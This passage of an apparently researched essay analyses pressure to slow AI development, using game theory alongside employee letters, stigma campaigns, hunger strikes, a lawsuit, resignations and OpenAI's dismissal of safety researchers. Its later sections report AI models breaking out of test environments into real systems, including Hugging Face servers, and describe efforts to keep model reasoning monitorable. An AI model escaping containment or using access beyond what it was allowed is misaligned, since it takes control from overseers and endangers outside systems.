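Employees had more leverage. Before the deadline, more than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to support Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned on 7 March over the agreement. Thirty-eight people working in AI filed a brief in the California case, arguing that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also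 lists a brief in the Washington case from employees of OpenAI and Google. A company's staff rarely defend a competitor in court, but these employees did not persuade their own employers to refuse the work.

### When a government pushes the other way

The earlier models need one more payoff to represent these disputes. Here, defecting means accepting unrestricted military work, and cooperating means insisting on limits. Disapproval from staff and customers, s, lowers the payoffs for accepting, T and P. A government penalty on refusing, g, lowers the payoffs for insisting on limits, R and S. If both fall on every company, only the difference between them, s − g, affects their choices. In the game that starts from 5, 3, 1 and 0, s = 2.5 produces harmony, but adding g = 2 turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

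At Google in 2018, g was close to zero, because the Pentagon let the company leave and hired others. A few resignations and the fear of more were enough to make Google go. Anthropic faced a penalty of possibly billions of dollars and still refused, so it must have put a very high value on the limits or on its reputation for keeping them. It told the court that abandoning the limits would erode the purpose its founders created it for. Few suppliers could say that about a contract term, so most companies would probably give in sooner.

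The Pentagon punished one company, and it could hardly have excluded every leading developer without losing access to their models. A penalty that falls only on a lone refuser lowers S, the payoff for refusing alone, but not R, the payoff for refusing together. When a sanction of 1.5 turns the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 into a stag hunt, each company must be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will also insist on limits. A penalty of 1 on a lone refuser raises that threshold to 75 per cent. By punishing Anthropic, the government made a joint refusal harder to organise, even among companies that would have liked one.

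If Altman meant what he said about sharing the two limits, Anthropic and OpenAI may have been in such a stag hunt. Each could have preferred both companies holding firm to neither doing so. But Hegseth had told Amodei that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised such concerns, and one capable vendor willing to accept all lawful uses could have defeated a joint refusal. Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several, so any one supplier, and any one company's employees, have less influence than Anthropic had in February. Employees who want to limit military AI would need to win over colleagues at several companies at once, as some have since tried to do over the speed of AI development.

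## Campaigns to stigmatise AI development

The employees and customers in those disputes objected to particular uses of AI. Other campaigners want people to condemn the development of advanced AI, whatever its use. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has made the fullest case for this. In an essay of May 2023, he predicted that a moral backlash could delay AGI, possibly by decades, but took no position on whether that would be good. Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, openly advocated such a backlash, calling for a global campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build superintelligence.

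### How stigma would slow AI

Miller starts from the idea that people treat harmful things as evil, which limits how far those things spread. Most people have already learned to fear AI from films and novels, so campaigners only need events that connect the fear to real products. He expected these to be job losses, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence by people who misuse or hack AI systems. Job losses would also supply organisers, since unemployed lawyers and programmers would have time, education and perhaps some savings.

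Once enough people saw AI research as evil, developers would come under pressure in four ways. Researchers would lose status, friends and even partners, and many would move to other well-paid technical work, such as cybersecurity or games. Investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling would avoid AI too, and because disgust spreads by association, a large company's share price might fall until it sold or closed its AI lab. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services would then refuse AI companies as customers. Politicians would find it easier to pass laws and sign treaties, and ordinary people would report secret projects to the authorities. Miller points out that stigma against human cloning came before the bans on it, and that American cannabis laws loosened as stigma against the drug faded.

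Miller expects shame to produce laws, which bind every firm in a country at once, and eventually treaties, which bind rival countries. This makes the proposal stronger than its critics often allow, because shame that worked only on individual firms would stop the most sensitive one and leave the others racing. With laws and treaties, one-sided restraint would be a temporary problem, although it could last for years.

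A norm also needs people to enforce it. In Han and colleagues' simulations, punishers lost ground because ordinary safe developers left the punishing to others. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how some rules about acceptable speech avoid this problem, because people shame both those who break them and those who fail to object. A fairly small core of believers can sustain such a norm, since everyone else joins in to protect themselves. This also makes the norm dangerous, because it can survive even if most people privately think it is wrong.

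Miller rules out violence, mainly because it would destroy the moral advantage that a campaign depends on. In a comment on his essay, he wrote that activists would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not enough to get researchers or executives hurt. A sympathetic reader replied that nobody could calibrate stigma that finely. Miller's own language makes this harder. In his 2025 talk, he described developers as "betrayers of our species" and "traitors to our nation", and a speaker cannot control how every listener in a large audience acts on such words.

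In later posts, he also argues that after a period of shame and isolation, developers should be able to redeem themselves by leaving and telling the public what they saw. People have more reason to comply if complying ends the sanction, as it did in the KAIST boycott. One of Miller's critics similarly argued that campaigners should call the work evil but not the worker, since people written off as evil have little reason to reconsider.

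Miller and his critics also disagree about whom to shame. He first proposed to stigmatise everyone "associated with" building AGI. When a critic objected that this could include people working on self-driving cars or trying to stop AI, he agreed to exempt narrow systems. But he still blames safety researchers at the leading companies, because he thinks they make reckless firms look responsible.

### Who would leave, and who would stay

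High pay is the most obvious reason to doubt that stigma would draw people away from AI companies. Miller himself complains that these companies pay people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms. To make someone leave, disapproval has to outweigh only what they would lose by taking another job. If a lab pays $900,000 and a cybersecurity firm would pay the same person $400,000, that loss is $500,000 a year plus any difference in how interesting the work is. Disapproval would be enough to move some people and nowhere near enough for others. The lab could keep more of them by raising pay, in which case stigma would make AI research more expensive, as a tax would.

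A company that expects an enormous reward can withstand fairly heavy stigma. Miller compares AI development with weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, which many investors shun, yet all five remain large industries. He says that stigma has slowed behaviour genetics and research on intelligence, but those fields depend on universities and public grants, and so did the biologists who paused their own experiments.

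Nobody has measured how many researchers would have to leave to slow AI development. In one online debate, a participant guessed that refusals by about 20 per cent of researchers at the major companies might delay advanced AI by five years. Another replied that even closing Google's AI labs would delay it by only a couple of months, because Meta, OpenAI or a Chinese company would make the next advance. They disagreed about how far others would make up for the lost work, and neither had data on this.

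The people who left would also be disproportionately those who worry about catastrophe. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers were worried and half of those 30 resigned, the lab would lose 15 per cent of its staff, but the worried share of those who remained would fall from 30 to 18 per cent. The same could happen among firms if criticism discouraged the careful ones and left AI development to the reckless ones.

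This was among the objections that the blogger Scott Alexander collected in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). The essay begins with the case for hostility. In the version read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander asks listeners to imagine oil companies and environmentalists attending the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He wrote that AI safety worked like this, although many of its members thought AI could end the world. He suggested that they should at least "glare a little" at a friend who took a job building more capable systems. The essay then gives reasons against such hostility, and many readers took it as an argument against slowing AI. Alexander later said that he had meant to survey opinions and was not against a slowdown.

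Whether slowing AI companies is worth losing their careful staff depends on what those staff can achieve from inside. Miller thinks a decade of friendly persuasion has failed, because capabilities have advanced faster than safety. More recently, Alexander argued that if worried people had never joined or founded AI companies, the world would have gained perhaps a couple of years and lost most of the industry's serious work on alignment. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise.

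What researchers do after leaving a lab also matters. Grace built a rough model in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also protects the other. In one example, the rival works only on speed, a player who works only on safety has no chance of winning, and an unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The player still does best to work only on safety, because making the rival somewhat safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace doubts that the model is very good, and its results are sensitive to the numbers. But it suggests that a researcher who leaves a lab to do published safety work could reduce the danger even if a less careful person took the vacant job, whereas one who left for a games company could reduce it only by slowing the lab down.

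### Friends and strangers

Shaming may also turn potential allies into enemies. In 2022, two of the largest AI safety teams were at OpenAI and DeepMind, so people who wanted safer AI needed good relations with the companies building it. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who feared that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

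Grace replies that asking for caution is not a betrayal. Most researchers do not want to destroy the world, and the median respondent in surveys of the field gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction. She argues that people who endanger others have no right to the silence of those they endanger, even if speaking up has drawbacks. She also says the objection applies only to people with such friendships to lose. Teachers, priests and trade unionists can criticise AI companies without damaging anyone's relations with OpenAI's safety team.

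Her reply works better for a polite demand to slow down than for Miller's campaign. An alignment researcher at OpenAI read one of Miller's posts and the discussion below it, which included comparisons with a Nazi war criminal. He wrote that the tactic would probably not work, and he wanted nothing to do with people who made such comparisons, whether or not they boycotted him. This is one person's reaction, and people do not always know what will change their minds. Still, he took the risks seriously and was willing to talk to critics, so he was the kind of insider a campaign might hope to win over.

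Many developers may not feel the disapproval, because their friends are mostly other developers and admirers. For this reason, one of Miller's critics preferred a boycott of every large technology company that funds AGI research. Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people will not give up Gmail or Windows, and that the people with real influence are those who know a developer personally. Parents and old friends can indeed influence a developer who ignores strangers. But Miller also observes that researchers in fields with a bad reputation tend to be unusually stubborn, because the less stubborn ones have left. If he is right, stigma would work best early on, and campaigners would then face a smaller workforce that cared much less about their opinion.

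### If China continues

Miller responds to the objection about China by arguing that the two countries are racing off a cliff. Once both understood this, he says, they could easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat. Grace's simplest games show how much this depends on the odds of disaster. Each player has ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but building may also cause a catastrophe in which both players lose everything.

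| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Build alone (T) | Neither builds (R) | Both build (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, a stag hunt between 45 and 90 per cent, and harmony above that. Miller puts the chance of extinction at "well over 50%", which probably makes the game a stag hunt. If so, he is right that neither country would want to cheat on a partner that had stopped, but wrong to call the agreement easy. At 50 per cent, each country would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other would hold back before it did the same. A social sanction of one unit on building would lower that figure to 60 per cent, but only if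 it affected both countries.

Grace stresses that she invented the numbers, and a worse catastrophe would make restraint attractive at lower odds. She also thinks that people exaggerate how foreign other countries are. In 2022 she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, much as Americans did. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

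Alexander has given two other answers, but neither does much to help a campaign to stop AI. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that no country won the race for electricity. Edison became rich, but his country did not come to rule the world, and all developed countries now have electricity. This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology, but not to Aschenbrenner, who thinks the winner could dominate everyone else. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critical summary of a later essay, Alexander also argued that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. With a lead that large, the United States could easily adopt safety rules and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if stigma drove researchers out of American labs and not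 Chinese ones.

### Technologies that societies gave up

Many of these objections rest on a belief that people will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Grace disputes this with a list of technologies that she thinks have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that can cause fatal heart disease. In most of these cases, people in different places had similar worries and reached similar decisions without a global treaty forcing countries to hold back.

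Grace's vaccine example is weaker than she makes it sound. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. In the 1960s, some children who received an experimental vaccine developed rheumatic fever, and in 1979 the FDA adopted a rule against including the bacterium or substances derived from it in certain vaccines. The rule discouraged developers but did not stop every trial. American researchers published the results of a new one in 2004, before the FDA withdrew the rule. Two decades later there was still no licensed vaccine, so scientific difficulty and weak commercial demand probably caused much of the delay. The FDA slowed this work out of caution, and stigma had little to do with it.

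Public fear played a larger part in slowing nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after decades of protest, and many other Western countries stopped building new ones. High construction costs also discouraged building, but public opposition can raise those costs, so the two causes are hard to separate. Not every country held back, however. China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991 and now has more than 50.

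These cases support Grace's main point, that economic value does not make a technology inevitable, but they are less helpful on rivalry between countries. Germany loses nothing when China builds a reactor, so Germans could give up nuclear power without worrying about who else had it. Human cloning is similar, since a country loses little if another country clones someone. But if Aschenbrenner is right about AI, a country that gives it up could lose its independence to one that does not. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison on Grace's list. Most countries have gone without them, but with the help of a treaty, inspections and allies who promised protection.

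### Petitions, hunger strikes and a lawsuit

Nobody has yet tried stigma on the scale that Miller proposes. Campaigners have mostly made specific demands, with varying amounts of moral criticism.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk launched a competing company, xAI, a few months later. Signing had not required him to give anything up, and he evidently did not expect it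 to bind him.

The demand also affected companies unequally. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as capable as GPT-4, so its rivals could have used the six months to catch up without breaking the terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may accept this if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, but the letter gave OpenAI no reason to expect that. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask developers to stop.

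The institute went further in its next major statement, in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. This mix of signatories makes it harder for companies to dismiss the demand as partisan. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and none of the companies stopped work. The statement did not name any company or set a deadline, so no executive had to explain a refusal.

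A few weeks earlier, individual protesters had tried to make it more uncomfortable for AI companies to refuse their demands. Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi, soon joined by Denys Sheremet, did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. The strikes drew press coverage but few participants, and ended without either company making that promise.

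Trazzi's demand was well suited to a stag hunt. A company that makes a conditional promise loses almost nothing if its rivals refuse to do the same, and the promise makes each rival a little more confident that restraint would be mutual. In January 2026, Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he would favour a pause if everyone else agreed to one. The hunger strikes may not have influenced him, since he had long said he would prefer slower progress. But his statement shows that a developer can accept such a demand far more easily than Reichstadter's, which would have required Anthropic to stop alone.

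A lawsuit does not need the developers' consent. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, so support for the suit comes from consumer and online-safety groups as well as people worried about extinction. The headline of their announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026), emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks.

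The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves. No defendant had filed a response by the following day, and no court had ruled on the claims.

If the plaintiffs won, a court order would bind five competitors at once, which no petition has done. It would remove each firm's fear of losing to the other four, but not its fear of losing to a foreign company or an American one outside the case. Even an unsuccessful suit costs the defendants legal fees and may force them to disclose documents. But the complaint uses the executives' own warnings as evidence against them. Executives may therefore say less about the danger, and campaigners have relied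 heavily on those warnings.

### Public unease and what it costs developers

Campaigners can point to polls in which most Americans are worried about AI. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in early 2026, 57 per cent said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's own survey, published with its 2025 statement, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Public Citizen has published an article headlined "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately".

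Telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes no effort, however, and does developers no harm. The same public uses AI in enormous numbers, and AI companies' shares have made large gains. The public faces its own version of the problem that developers complain about. A person can think AI too risky and still use it every day, because one customer's refusal would not make the world any safer.

These polls also measure opinions of AI rather than stigma against the people who build it. Miller's mechanism requires the public to think badly of those people and treat them accordingly. A better test would be to ask people whether they would object to a daughter taking a job at OpenAI, or to ask computer science students whether they would be embarrassed to accept one. Signs that stigma was affecting developers would be rejected job offers, higher pay demands and investors staying away. There is little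 evidence yet that public disapproval has caused any of these on a large scale.

Unease has more effect when people can act on it together. Residents who persuade a council to refuse permission for a data centre create an obstacle that a developer cannot ignore, even if the residents care mainly about electricity bills and noise. Voters can also put pressure on developers through Congress. Swenson noted that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, were stressing the need to regulate AI, while President Trump had so far encouraged companies to police themselves. A law would constrain engineers who do not care what their neighbours think, and would also apply to their employers' American rivals.

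## Pressure from employees of AI companies

AI developers depend on their employees, because few people know how to train a frontier model. Most outsiders who want to slow AI have no such leverage. Google probably gave up Project Maven because it feared losing employees with these skills. Employees also know what their company's unreleased models can do and how carefully the company tests them. Because the company hired them to build the technology, executives can't easily claim that they don't understand it, as they can with protesters.

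Employees also have more to lose than protesters. Many hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, and a company can dismiss staff who embarrass it.

### One resignation and many

A single resignation slows a company only if the replacement takes time to find, does worse work or costs more. Suppose a lab has 200 equally productive researchers. One resigns, the post stays empty for four months, and the new researcher then does 90 per cent as much work. In the first year the lab loses 0.4 of one researcher's annual output, which is 0.2 per cent of the lab's total, or about 18 hours of progress. If the lab hires the replacement from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and this continues until a lab hires someone new to the industry. The loss to the industry therefore depends on how the newcomer's work compares with that of the researcher who resigned, and on whether that researcher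 has left the industry.

When many employees resign at once, the company may run out of replacements. Suppose staff want it to delay a model for outside testing, and the delay would cost $200 million. The company can replace the first 20 people who leave at a cost of $2 million each, but after that there are no suitable candidates, and each further vacancy costs $10 million. Twenty resignations would cost $40 million, so the company would refuse. Thirty-seven would cost $210 million, so it would do better to agree.

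It is difficult to get 37 researchers to resign. Suppose each worried researcher would pay $1 million to secure the testing, and resigning costs each of them $500,000. One person's resignation changes the outcome only if exactly 36 others resign. With fewer, the testing still doesn't happen, and with more, it would have happened anyway. Resigning is therefore worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 per cent sure of being decisive, and hardly anyone could be. Nobody resigning is an equilibrium, even though every worried researcher would prefer that 37 resign.

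A conditional pledge could solve much of this problem. Staff could promise to resign together, but only if 37 people sign. Signing then carries little risk if too few others join, and if the company believes the threat, nobody has to leave.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. This is the clearest demonstration of AI employees' collective power, but they used it to restore a chief executive. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Staff who wanted a slowdown would probably find it much harder to win such a majority, because they would be asking colleagues to act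 against their financial interests.

### Quitting if others would quit

In an online discussion in 2025, an Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee thought a decades-long global moratorium would probably be an improvement, but stayed because it seemed valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. The employee would probably have quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other labs had felt the same way.

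The idea is that people who reason alike will probably choose alike, so each can treat their own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let p be the probability that the rival makes the same choice. Holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth p + 5(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Many game theorists reject this calculation, arguing that one person's decision does not cause the other's and that racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival has decided.

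The employee stayed for a more practical reason. Few people at other labs seemed to reason this way, so quitting would have meant cooperating with a "defect-bot", a program that always defects. A conditional pledge would avoid the theoretical dispute, because each person's resignation really would depend on the others'.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued in the same discussion that employees who publicly demanded a ban would lose influence inside their companies and achieve little, since famous scientists were already warning about the danger. The researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, were willing to do it. A critic replied that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues to speak. The critic also thought that cheerful public statements by safety researchers mislead people into thinking the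 experts have the danger under control.

### Warnings from OpenAI in 2024

In 2024, the dispute was largely about whether staff could speak at all. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and the company's chief scientist, left the same week. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists both men among the insiders who raised the alarm, but Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely.

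Days later, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman soon apologised, and within about a week of the report OpenAI released most former staff from the promise. This is good evidence that former employees influenced company policy, because OpenAI changed the rule they had exposed and had no other obvious reason to do so that week. But the change was a small concession for OpenAI and did not slow its research.

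In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In 2025 California passed a law protecting some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their managers. The letter may have contributed to the law, but the state's lawmakers were already considering AI safety legislation when it appeared.

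### The July 2026 statement

By the summer of 2026, employees could criticise the race to develop AI with their employers' approval. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a joint statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The campaign's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 names. By September, more than 1,300 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

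The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees.

The employees wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a slowdown to be possible later but, as Stan points out, were not asking for one immediately.

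The statement put little pressure on the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The employees who signed did not ask their employers for anything or threaten to leave, whereas Google's staff had asked Google to give up Maven. Signing also carried little risk for someone whose chief executive or chief scientist had already signed.

The statement could still have given rival companies some assurance. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a lab would be more confident that its rivals would join a pause if it learned that their chief scientists want a way to slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma the news would change nothing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in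 his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to this growing concern among researchers. She gives no evidence for the link, and a simpler explanation is that both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The companies paused training while they investigated, and might well have done so even if nobody had signed anything. The pauses were also partial, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

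If the companies are right that they could soon automate AI research, their employees are also losing bargaining power. A company that can use software to do a departing researcher's work has less reason to fear one resignation, or even 37.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

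Coxon gave up far more by resigning than he would have by signing a petition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as the company was preparing to go public, so he had no financial stake in exaggerating the power of its technology. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), so his departure removed a small amount of capabilities work without moving it to a rival.

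Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's warning, which made it difficult to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

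The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes a flood of messages inside Anthropic. Neither the view count nor the account of the messages shows how many colleagues changed their plans.

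Four days after the post, the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace. Coxon may have pushed them to do so, but he and the executives had all seen the same break-outs that summer, and more than a thousand employees had already asked for a way to slow down. The timing alone doesn't show which of these influenced the executives.

Jacob Coxon's effect on politicians is a little easier to trace. The News International credited his resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Senator Bernie Sanders backed Coxon's warning and promised a bill that would pause AI development and outlaw superintelligence (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the resignation probably affected his timing more than his opinion. Because of the resignation,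 the speaker of New York's city council also invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, while the council was considering several AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

### Where worried researchers work

Many AI researchers think their field could cause a catastrophe, but few are known to have left it for that reason. Marks, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that among employees of AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If worry usually drove people out, senior employees would probably be less concerned, because the most worried would leave before they became senior. The pattern suggests that concern can be a reason to stay, but it is one person's impression, and Anthropic is unusual because its founders were worried about AI when they started it.

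Several of the best-known employees to leave AI companies continued developing AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. The venture-capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain part of the difference, but so may its popular coding tools and the rising value of its shares. If moral concern motivates such moves, companies have a reason to compete on safety, because the developer that seems more careful gains staff, but the industry doesn't get smaller.

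Some researchers leave without making a clear demand, but an insider's knowledge gives a warning more weight only if the insider says what is wrong. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, published his resignation letter in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked it for expressing deep concern about "something".

Better evidence comes from other kinds of work. The economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that jobs people consider immoral tend to pay more, and that the people who mind immoral acts least are the most likely to take those jobs. They found both patterns in a laboratory experiment, where they could control what the work involved. Moral concern therefore affects who takes a job, but high pay can offset much of the effect, and many AI researchers think their work is good.

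Resignations may understate the effect of moral concern, because people who never apply for a job leave no public record. A useful test would be to compare how many candidates accepted offers from Anthropic before and after 8 September, and to check whether other technology companies saw the same change. The companies have these figures but little reason to publish them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

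On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

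OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave Forlini no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

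The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. According to the open letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

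Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published its findings. Wang confirms that she opened an email she should not have seen, but says it was an accident. Her account doesn't support the idea that OpenAI dismissed her for talking to evaluators. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. A company could reasonably worry about such messages, but their existence does not show that anyone shared a secret.

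Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. Staff who don't know exactly what the offence was may avoid contacts that the company would have allowed. Korbak and colleagues, who had an obvious interest in saying so, wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak. In the earlier numerical example, if employees could be dismissed for organising a pledge, even signing it would be risky, and the company could break up the group before it reached 37.

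Balesni's work shows why contact with outsiders matters for a slowdown. He was coordinating an effort by several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Each company might gain by switching to a more capable design that was harder to monitor, so a joint commitment could help them all. Employees of different companies who know and trust each other are well placed to arrange one, but they have to discuss their employers' technical plans with competitors, which confidentiality rules are meant to prevent. Balesni said that he had removed sensitive details and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

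Staff who raised concerns only inside the company did not always fare better. Constantin describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times report about two other OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the two had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If both reports are accurate, the employees were right about the danger but had too little influence to change the schedule.

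The lawmakers asked Altman to answer their questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Because they were in the minority party, they could not compel him to reply, but their party takes control of the House in January 2027.

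## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

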